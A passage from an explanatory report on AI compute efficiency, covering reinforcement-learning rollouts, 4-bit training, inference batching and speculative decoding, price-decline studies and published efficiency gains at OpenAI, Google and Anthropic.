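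### Waiting for samples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, training depends on responses that the model generates, either on separate chips or on the same chips in an earlier phase. In the data behind *RollPacker* (2025), the longest responses in a batch were 25 to 32 times the typical length. If training waits for the whole batch, most of the chips sit idle while the last few responses finish. Extra chips don't help much, because a model writes each response one token at a time, and *DORA* (2026) notes that memory speed limits this work more than arithmetic does.

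The usual remedy is to run generation and training at the same time. *LlamaRL* (2025) does this, and also pauses long responses and resumes them in a later round. DeepSeek now uses such asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). But the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself, and *ReFlow* (2026) warns that training can become unstable if the versions differ too much. A lab could therefore raise utilisation but lose algorithmic efficiency. *RollPacker* avoids using outdated attempts by grouping the prompts that lead to long responses into a few dedicated rounds.

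During reinforcement learning, MFU covers only the chips that train the model, which are a small part of the cluster. For each chip that trained Beam, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate attempts.

### Fewer bits per number

Labs can also raise the peak itself by using fewer bits to store each number. Many models train with 16. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to move, and more of the circuits that multiply such numbers fit in the same space on a chip. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the peak rate of two of its recent chips, the GB200 and the GB300, is twice as high for multiplying 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. With 4-bit numbers, the GB200 is four times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, and the GB300 is six times as fast.

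The 4-bit format introduces rounding error because it can represent only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To reduce this error, Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers its own scaling factor, but one very large number in a block can still force the small ones to zero. Rounding errors in the same direction can also add up over a training run, so Nvidia rounds some numbers up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely.

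Nvidia tested 4-bit training on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model's final loss was slightly more than 1.5 percent higher than that of an 8-bit model trained following DeepSeek-V3's approach. The 4-bit and 8-bit models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro (62.58 and 62.62 percent), but the 4-bit model did worse on coding.

Training failed when Nvidia used 4 bits in all the layers that do most of the multiplication, so the company kept about 15 percent of them at higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model with all these layers in 4 bits broke down only after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

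Training in 4-bit precision gives a much smaller speed-up than the chips' peak rates suggest, because only some of the work is matrix multiplication and the chips also spend time converting numbers between formats. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models of the Llama 3 design. The 16-bit version processed 18,800 tokens per second on each chip. A conservative 4-bit recipe processed 27,100, or 1.44 times as many, and ended with a loss 0.87 percent higher than the 16-bit version. A faster 4-bit recipe processed 37,200, nearly twice the 16-bit rate, with a loss 2.11 percent higher.

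Even these gaps in loss can cancel most of the gain in speed. When Nvidia compared two 4-bit formats, the worse one finished about one percentage point further above the 16-bit loss and needed 36 percent more tokens to match the better one. If each point requires 36 percent more compute, Hu's faster recipe doubles speed but loses a factor of 1.9 in effective compute. The cautious one loses a factor of 1.3, which leaves a gain of about 10 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted curve gives similar penalties. This is a rough conversion between different models and datasets, and it may overstate the penalty, since lower precision hurts benchmark scores less than it hurts loss.

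Larger runs look more promising. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained mostly in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens. Its loss was on average less than 0.4 percent above the 16-bit level. Nvidia estimated this gap by switching copies of the model to 16 bits for short stretches rather than training a second model from the start.

### Comparing published percentages

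Training in 4 bits instead of 16 doesn't change a run's FLOP count, but the run may finish sooner. Its MFU depends on which precision's peak is used as the denominator. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses the peak for the precision of the run, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the 16-bit peak. Hu follows the second convention and gets 86.3 percent for his faster 4-bit recipe. On a chip whose 4-bit peak is four times as high, that would be about 22 percent of the 4-bit peak. Either convention works in the formula for C if the peak in the formula is the one used to calculate the MFU.

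Training labeled "4-bit" may not run at the 4-bit rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that in later training stages, DeepSeek rounds some weights to 4 bits but converts them to 8 bits before multiplying, so those multiplications run at the 8-bit rate.

The table puts several published results on the 16-bit scale. They include the continued training of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Turkish legal text, reported in *Mecellem Models* (2026), and Nvidia's speed test of DeepSeek-V3, which reached 1.233 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

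| Run or test | Source | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, main run, average | *Beam Model Technical Report* | 18% |
| Beam, main run, steady | *Beam Model Technical Report* | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B on H100s, median | *Mecellem Models* | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 design, 8 billion parameters, 16-bit speed test | Hu | about 44% (calculated) |
| The same design, faster 4-bit recipe | Hu | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, speed test | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | about 55% (calculated with Beam's peak) |

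The speed tests give the highest figures, partly because they leave out the restarts and slow warm-ups of a real run. The definition of required work also varies. Reflection's formula omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which made up only about 2 percent of the total in the main run but grow with the length of the passage. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7 percent when it trained on passages of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 percent at 512,000, and some of this apparent drop comes from omitting those operations.

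## How much serving work the same chips can do

Chips that serve users usually run even further below their peak rate than chips in a training run, because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Several methods reduce the waiting or the work, and together they can multiply a serving cluster's output without adding chips. The gain is hard to measure because a cluster can also produce more tokens by making each user wait longer or by generating longer answers than the task needs.

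### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A dense model uses the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in both phases.

Prefill and decode differ in how often the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. In prefill, it fetches each parameter once and applies it to many tokens of the prompt. In decode, it fetches every parameter again for each new token and uses each for only one multiplication and one addition.

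Suppose an H100 serves a dense model with 20 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each. The parameters take up 40 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, and the chip can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 8 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 0.08 seconds at the chip's peak rate. Writing a 500-token answer takes a quarter as many operations, or 0.02 seconds at the same rate. But the answer takes about 6 seconds to write, because the chip has to read all 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and each read takes 12 milliseconds.

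Prefill therefore needs fast arithmetic, and decode needs fast memory. Operators can run the two on separate groups of chips, so one user's long prompt doesn't delay another user's answer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calls this *disaggregated* serving, and its *InferenceX v2* says frontier labs use it in production.

### Batching

In *batching*, the chip works on many requests at once and uses each parameter it fetches for all of them, which reduces memory traffic per token.

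The number of requests that fit depends on their *attention states*. These are intermediate results that the model stores for every token in a conversation, because it needs them to write later tokens. Engineers call the store the *KV cache*. Suppose the states take 0.2 megabytes per token and each conversation has 2,000 tokens, so that a request needs 0.4 gigabytes. The H100 in the example has 40 gigabytes left after the parameters, enough for 100 requests. One step writes one token for every user in the batch. With B requests, it takes

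time per step = (40 + 0.4 × B) / 3,350 seconds

| Requests at once | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per chip-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 ms | 83 | 83 |
| 10 | 13.1 ms | 76 | 760 |
| 30 | 15.5 ms | 64 | 1,930 |
| 100 | 23.9 ms | 42 | 4,190 |

Going from 1 request to 100 raises the chip's output 50-fold but halves the speed of each user's answer. Even then, the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, since the calculations for 100 tokens need only 4 of the 24 milliseconds at its peak rate. Memory space is the limit, so long conversations are expensive to serve. If each conversation had 20,000 tokens, only ten would fit, and the chip would generate about 420 tokens a second. These figures are upper limits because they leave out prefill and software overhead.

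Waiting for the longest answer in a batch to finish wastes chip time, as it does in reinforcement learning. *Continuous batching* avoids this by replacing each request with a new one as soon as its answer is finished.

### Reused states, smaller numbers and guessed tokens

Storing attention states saves operations because the model would otherwise have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token it writes. A server can save more by keeping the states after an answer ends, in case the next request begins with the same text. This happens constantly with coding agents, in which a model calls software tools, reads the results and continues, because each request to the model includes the whole conversation so far. An agent that makes 50 requests and adds 1,000 tokens each time sends about 1.3 million tokens in total, but a server that has kept the states has to process only the 50,000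 new tokens. This reduces prefill work, but the stored states take up memory that could have held other users' requests.

*Quantisation*, which stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits, saves memory space and traffic. Storing the example's parameters in 8 bits halves their size to 20 gigabytes and makes room for 150 requests. The chip then generates about 6,300 tokens a second, 50% more than before, at the same speed for each user. Also storing the attention states in 8 bits makes room for 300 requests and raises the output to about 12,600 tokens a second, three times the original. As in training, rounding errors can make the results worse.

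*Speculative decoding* saves memory traffic by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it processes a prompt, and keeps them up to the first wrong one. It also supplies one token of its own. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the answers are statistically the same as the large model's own. If each guess is right with probability a, independently of the others, then with k guesses the average yield is

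tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

When a is 0.8, one guess yields 1.8 tokens per pass and three guesses yield 2.95. The method uses extra arithmetic, so its benefit shrinks once the chip is busy. With 100 requests in the example, checking three guesses for each raises the arithmetic time from 4 to 16 milliseconds per step, which is still less than the 24 milliseconds that memory access takes. With 300 requests, the arithmetic would take 48 milliseconds if the chip calculates in 16 bits, and the gain would fall from almost 3-fold to about 1.5-fold. Savings from separate methods can't simply be multiplied, because some methods use the same spare capacity.

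### Sparse models and routing

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves operations but not memory space, since the next token may need any of the others. It also saves memory traffic when the chip handles a single request, because the chip reads only the experts (groups of parameters) that the current token needs. In a large batch, the tokens go to different experts, so the chip reads nearly all of them and little traffic is saved.

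The batch also has to be much larger to keep each expert busy. If a model has 256 experts and sends each token to 8, a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert only one token on average. Giving each expert 100 tokens takes a batch of 3,200, far more than one chip can hold. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips and combine the requests from all those chips, which is called *wide expert parallelism*.

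As in training, the links between chips can then become the bottleneck. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) credits much of Nvidia's lead in serving sparse models to its NVL72 rack, whose fast links join 72 chips, compared with 8 in a standard server. A lab with older racks or too few users to fill the batch may therefore not get a sparse model's theoretical advantage.

*Routing* saves operations and memory by sending easy requests to a smaller model, or by having the same model think for less time. AI Central's *The Thinking Dial* describes a router OpenAI built into GPT-5 that directs each query to quick processing or deeper reasoning, depending on which it needs. Suppose a router sends 70 percent of requests to a small model that uses a tenth as much chip time per request as the large one. The average request then takes 37 percent as much chip time as before, so the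 same chips can handle 2.7 times as many requests. If a tenth of the small model's answers are poor and users have to resend those requests to the large model, the gain falls to about 2.3 times.

### Throughput against speed per user

The capacity of a serving cluster depends on how fast it must answer each user. Its operator can increase total output by processing requests in larger batches, but each answer then takes longer, so capacity is a curve of total output against speed for each user. An overnight job that summarises documents can run at the slow end of the curve, while a programmer waiting for an answer needs a faster setting.

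The choice has a large effect on cost. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, an analysis by a consultancy, calculates cost at a chosen speed as

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × cost of a chip per hour / (3,600 × tokens per chip-second)

At an assumed $3 an hour, the H100 in the example produces a million tokens for about $10 when it serves one user at a time, and for 20 cents when it serves 100 at once. The chip, model and software are the same in both cases.

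A new method can raise one part of the curve more than another. Speculative decoding helps most at the fast end, where batches are small and chips have arithmetic capacity to spare, while storing attention states in fewer bits helps most at the slow end, where memory runs out. Hardware comparisons also vary along the curve. According to a summary of InferenceX v2 on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, Nvidia's Blackwell chips produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as its older Hopper chips, depending on the speed required.

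### How InferenceX and AA-AgentPerf measure it

SemiAnalysis measures the whole curve with InferenceX, an open-source benchmark launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) argue in *InferenceMAX* that new chips improve performance in yearly steps while serving software improves every day. The benchmark therefore repeats its tests every night with recent software. It reports tokens per second for each chip and for each user, and an estimated cost per million tokens (Tom's Hardware, *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*).

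Better software alone can greatly increase a chip's output. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI355X chip went from about 20 to 2,256 tokens per second within 26 days when serving the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the speed for each user rose from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens per second. But the first result came from software that had barely been adapted to a new model, and even 9.4 tokens per second is slow for a live conversation. The gain was smaller when the same chip served Alibaba's Qwen3.5. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* gives its peak output as 1,300 tokens per second in February and 6,400 in May, after better software and a different way of splitting the model across chips. A lab that has already tuned its software for its own model probably has less to gain.

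Even with independent data, vendors can choose comparisons that favour their own chips. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that Nvidia chose favourable settings for a cost comparison at Nvidia's 2026 conference, including 4-bit numbers and three guessed tokens per pass. With 8-bit numbers and no guessing, AMD finds its chip cheaper per token than Nvidia's GB300 when many users each get at least 60 tokens a second. But these settings favour AMD and switch off techniques that a lab might well use.

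AA-AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once while meeting set speed targets. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the method, which replays recorded agent sessions. According to Nvidia, the requests average about 27,000 tokens and include simulated pauses while the agent's tools run. Nvidia lists three levels of service for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The slowest requires three quarters of requests to get at least 30 tokens per second and 95 percent to get their first token within 10 seconds. The other two require 100 and 300 tokens per second, with waits of at most 5 and 3 seconds.

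At the slowest level, Nvidia reports that its GB300 system serves 61,400 agents per megawatt and its older H200 serves 2,600, a ratio of about 24. The ratio per chip is higher, at about 41 (57.5 agents against 1.4), because each GB300 chip uses more power. The megawatt figures exclude much of a data centre's consumption, including cooling and networking, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only the measured power of the chips and their memory.

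Nvidia is reporting on its own product and credits its own engineers for the result, though Artificial Analysis designed the test. AMD did not submit a system. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis staff set up the AMD chips and measured 3,551 agents per megawatt, a result AMD's engineers might have improved on. The comparison between two generations of Nvidia chips also combines new hardware with software written for it, so it doesn't show how much more work an owner of H200s could do with them. Nvidia claims that its next system, Vera Rubin, achieves up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, but that figure comes from its own preview and a different agent benchmark.

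### Tokens and finished tasks

More tokens per second are useful only if the model doesn't need more tokens to do the same work. The capacity that matters to a user is

tasks per chip-second = tokens per chip-second × success rate / tokens per attempt

Suppose a lab replaces a model with one that writes twice as many tokens per second but uses three times as many for each task. At the same success rate, the lab's chips would complete two thirds as many tasks as before. The new model would have to succeed 1.5 times as often to complete as many tasks as the old one.

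The Brooks Review's *LLM vIPD* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Flash writes about 78,000 tokens per task on a set of benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 26,000. These estimates are rough because the Brooks Review had to infer the number of tasks for most models. It also compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5's output costs half as much per token as Claude Fable 5's, but only about 42 percent less per task because Opus 5 writes more. Including the cost of reading prompts and stored text, the difference per task is 26 percent.

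A task can cost more even when token prices fall. Anthropic charges 75 percent less for storing text for reuse with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. But a benchmark task cost $3.69 with Fable 5.1 and $3.14 with Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), because the newer model's reasoning and answers cost more. Some of the extra spending may have bought better answers.

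Counting agents instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate by Epoch AI that the memory shipped with AI chips from 2025 to 2027 could support 30 to 60 million agents running Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion running DeepSeek V4 Pro. But an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro may finish less work than one running Claude Fable 5.

### What goes into a price

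Outsiders rarely know how many tokens a lab's chips produce, but they can see what it charges. Price is a tempting measure of efficiency for that reason, and it has four main parts:

price per task = (cost per chip-second × tokens per task / tokens per chip-second) × markup

A tenfold fall in price could come from chips that are 1.4 times cheaper, a markup that is 1.5 times smaller and a 4.8-fold gain in tasks per chip-second. It could also come with a much smaller gain in tasks per chip-second if the seller is losing money. Nils Lehr, a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter, objected to its latest price study, arguing that investors are subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses.

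The choice of speed complicates this further. In the batching example, processing 100 requests at once instead of 10 cuts the cost per token by more than 80 percent. A seller that gains enough customers to fill larger batches can therefore lower its price by that much without any new method. The chips produce more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly.

An outsider can infer little from OpenAI's recent prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent in the summer of 2026, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, but didn't change the price of its flagship. The cut could reflect a change in any part of the formula.

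### Following the cheapest route to a score

Most price studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes an early study of this kind, which found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score.

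How the trend is fitted can matter nearly as much. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, a forum post, fits a trend line to the same coding benchmark data in three ways. The resulting halving times for cost are 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or annual declines of about 30-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It measures the cost of answering a question rather than the price per token, which accounts for some models needing more tokens than others. From 2023, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual decline was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The five-year trend is less certain because the values before 2023 are extrapolated from the later trend and outside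 research.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye (2026) suggest in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If so, prices fall early on partly because companies lose market power. Labs may also tune later models to well-known benchmarks, a caveat from the full report that is cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

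In their main example, Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, for 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna could match it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop in price. They date o3 to January 31, 2025, but the January release was the smaller o3-mini, and o3 came out in April. If their price for Luna is the one after OpenAI's 80 percent price cut, the cut alone accounts for a factor of 5 in that drop.

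### Removing hardware and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, try to isolate the technical part of the decline. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)) and t is time. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a constant score. The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

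For those models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that the price might not have fallen at all. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as the leading models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

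To reduce the effect of competition, the team repeated the analysis with open models only. Anyone can host an open model, so hosts should find it hard to charge much more than their costs. The annual decline was 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. To remove hardware, they assumed that the same chip performance gets 30 percent cheaper every year and divided by 1.43. That leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. (The Epoch AI page they cite is titled as a 30 percent annual rise in performance per dollar. On that reading the divisor would be 1.3, and the result about 3.6-fold.)

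The 3-fold figure is the most useful of these for judging what the same chips can do, but it depends on the choice of models. With all the open models included, the hardware-adjusted price falls 1.9-fold on AIME and rises by about 18 percent a year on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a low price for these scores, such as speed. The remaining gain can't be credited to serving software alone, because it also includes smaller and better-trained models, fuller batches and any change in the hosts' margins.

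### An index of the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. The study combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. It then estimates

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

where δ is a separate term for each month. The change in δ is the change in price for a model of constant capability.

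From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95 percent interval of 0.11 to 0.89). The prices of models already on sale fell by only 7 percent a year, because companies seldom change the price of an existing model. The larger fall comes from new models that are better but cost about the same as the ones they surpass.

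| Study | What it follows | Annual fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13× | 7–19× (across benchmarks) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score, best-value models | 5–12× | 0.7–32× (90%, three benchmarks) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open models, after dividing out hardware | about 3× | 1.4–7.9× (90%, two benchmarks) |
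| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, all models | 1.7× | 1.1–2.4× (95%) |

Zhu's figure is much lower partly because it gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people buy. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year when weighted equally and more than 20-fold when weighted by use. But averaging can't fully explain the gap, since even the lowest prices in the full dataset fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Price per token also excludes savings from shorter answers, which Roodman's cost per question includes.

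The capability scale is another source of doubt. Six of the benchmarks that link old and new models showed signs that labs may have trained on the test questions. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but slowed the estimated fall from 0.51 to 0.34 a year, and the interval around the slower estimate includes zero. A price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale as well as on their order.

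Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but failed, and the November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the result published in August. In logarithms, the estimated price rises by 0.31 a year when the calculation starts in April 2025, rises by 0.79 when it starts in September 2025, and falls by 0.48 when it starts in March 2026. All three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. The calculation would therefore miss any change in a model's token use per task since its release.

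## Efficiency programmes inside labs and how their results are reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published results from efforts to make their software more efficient, often using their own models for much of the work. The published gains range from 0.7 percent to 52-fold. They can't be compared directly, because they apply to very different shares of a lab's chips, and most of the announcements don't state the share.

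### From a saving to capacity

Suppose a lab cuts the chip time needed for some kind of work by a fraction c, and that this work takes up a share s of its chips. The lab can now produce its old output with only 1 − s × c of the chips. If it puts the freed chips to use and keeps the same mix of work, its total capacity grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s × c)

If a lab cuts the compute needed for all its work by 20 percent, its capacity rises 1.25-fold (1 / 0.8). Halving the compute needed for work that uses 5 percent of its chips raises capacity about 1.03-fold (1 / 0.975). Even if that work needed no compute, capacity would rise only 1.05-fold. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

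Labs report some gains as cuts in cost and others as increases in output. If the same chips produce g times as much output, each unit takes 1/g as long, so the cost per unit falls by 1 − 1/g. A 15 percent increase in output is therefore a 13 percent cut in cost. When a lab makes two savings on the same work, it should multiply the fractions of the cost that remain. Cuts of 20 and 10 percent leave 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the original cost if the second saving works as well after the first as it would alone.

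The rule uses chip time, but companies usually measure costs in dollars. Suppose a lab's serving cost per request falls by 20 percent while the price of an hour of chip time falls by 10 percent. Chip time per request has then fallen by only 11 percent, so serving capacity rises 1.125-fold rather than the 1.25-fold calculated from dollar costs.

### OpenAI's serving costs

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the software that runs its models. Sol rewrote *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips, and looked for calculations the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. OpenAI says that this and Sol's other kernel work cut "end-to-end serving costs" by 20 percent.

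Sol also worked on the small draft model that guesses tokens in speculative decoding. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then launched and monitored its training. OpenAI reports that this raised "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15 percent.

The company doesn't explain whether the second gain is part of the first, which matters for serving capacity.

| Reading | Growth in serving capacity |
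|---|---|
| The 20% cut already includes the better draft model | 1.25× |
| The gains are separate, and generating tokens takes 60% of chip time (an assumed share) | 1.36× |
| The gains are separate, and the second applies to all serving work | 1.44× |

OpenAI's engineers attribute the 20 percent cost reduction to kernels and the 15 percent gain to the draft model, which suggests the gains are separate. OpenAI's later statements were vaguer. A day later, its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) stated only that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, which leaves room for other causes. In September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI credited improvements to its serving software in general, which could include the draft model. The news agency that wrote the article,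 not OpenAI, described the 15 percent gain as "additional".

"Token-generation efficiency" is also ambiguous. It could mean tokens per chip-second or the number of tokens the large model accepts in each pass. A better draft model always increases the tokens accepted per pass, but it improves tokens per chip-second less when the chips are already busy. The cautious reading is therefore a 1.25-fold gain, which still assumes that OpenAI measured costs in chip time and that the saving covers everything it serves.

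The effect on the whole company is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that serving took up about 26 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If that share were still the same, a 20 percent cut in serving costs would raise total capacity by about 6 percent, and the saving under the most generous reading in the table would raise it by 9 percent.

OpenAI gives no figures for some of the savings it describes. Its engineers also used Sol to find better ways of distributing requests among chips, which they say reduced costs "dramatically". They had previously relied on rules of thumb for settings such as batch size, because there were too many combinations to test. With Sol, they can search for the best settings for each type of request. Without figures, it is unclear whether either change saved more than the kernels did.

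OpenAI also saves computation in its *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. The harness cuts off a tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model asks for a different limit, and it loads the descriptions of many tools only when the model needs them. It adds new material only at the end of a conversation, so the server can reuse stored attention states. Shorter prompts let the same chips finish more tasks, but a figure for tokens per second would not show that gain.

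The Information reported a much larger saving at OpenAI, citing one person with knowledge of internal discussions. Engineers had told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of running existing models. When they applied the new techniques to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, the number of Nvidia chips needed for those users fell at one point to "just a couple hundred". The report doesn't identify the techniques, though it lists quantisation, stored states, batching and routing as possibilities.

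The small number of chips involved limits how much capacity the efficiency gain could have freed. If the gain halved the number of chips needed, OpenAI freed another couple of hundred. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the company had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s or more, so this raised its capacity by about 0.01 percent. Even a hundredfold reduction, from 20,000 chips to 200, would have freed only about 1 percent of its capacity.

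The techniques would matter far more if they worked for all users. Halving the cost of all serving would raise OpenAI's total capacity by about 15 percent at serving's 2024 share of the total. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that guests can use very few of ChatGPT's features, so the gain might not carry over to the full product. Guests probably ask shorter questions and don't run coding agents for hours, which makes their requests easier to batch or send to small models.

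The same article mentions an open-source method from DeepSeek that speeds up requests by 60 to 85 percent. If that meant output per chip, the cost of a given amount of output would fall by 38 to 46 percent. If it meant speed for each user, capacity might not rise at all. Because the method is open source, other companies can run it to check DeepSeek's claim.

### Google's fleet and Anthropic's speed test

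Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further attempts. One of the agent's programs helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had used the program for over a year when the paper was published, and reported that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

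By the rule above, that is a capacity gain of about 1.007-fold, with no need to guess the share. But the gain may not be in AI chips. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the program targets machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have another, such as ordinary processor time. Google's data centres also run its search engine, email and video, so much of the recovered capacity may be in machines that never train or serve a large model.

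AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini. The kernel ran 23 percent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. A 23 percent speed-up cuts the kernel's own running time by about 19 percent, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time (0.01 / 0.187). If Google had published only the 23 percent figure, a reader could have overestimated the saving in training time by a factor of 20.

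AlphaEvolve achieved an even larger speed-up, of up to 32.5 percent, in a FlashAttention kernel. Google did not report a corresponding cut in training or serving time, so the effect on capacity is unknown.

Google Cloud has since repeated the figures of 0.7, 23 and 1 percent in its marketing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a one-year update, adds new results but no new figure for computing capacity. For example, a Google database now writes 20 percent less redundant data to storage, and software takes up nearly 9 percent less storage space. The update also reports that Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's own gain from the new kernel was 1 percent, perhaps because its engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's training code.

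The speed-ups reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* depend even more on the quality of the starting code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

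Anthropic presents this as a measure of Claude's skill at research engineering, not of the company's own efficiency. The starting code evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement, since one person can make it four times as fast in a working day. Production code that a large team has already optimised would leave far less. The effect on total capacity also depends on the share of chips the work uses. If Anthropic found a 52-fold speed-up for work on 5 percent of its chips, its total capacity would rise by 5 percent.

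A less dramatic case in the same essay may have saved more chip time. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic doesn't report how many chips the jobs used. Fixes like this directly raise goodput but seldom appear in accounts of efficiency.

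### What customers and investors see

Staff hear about efficiency gains as savings on a particular workload, as OpenAI's engineers did with ChatGPT's guest users, while customers mostly see changes in price. OpenAI told customers that it was passing on its efficiency gains when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20 percent.

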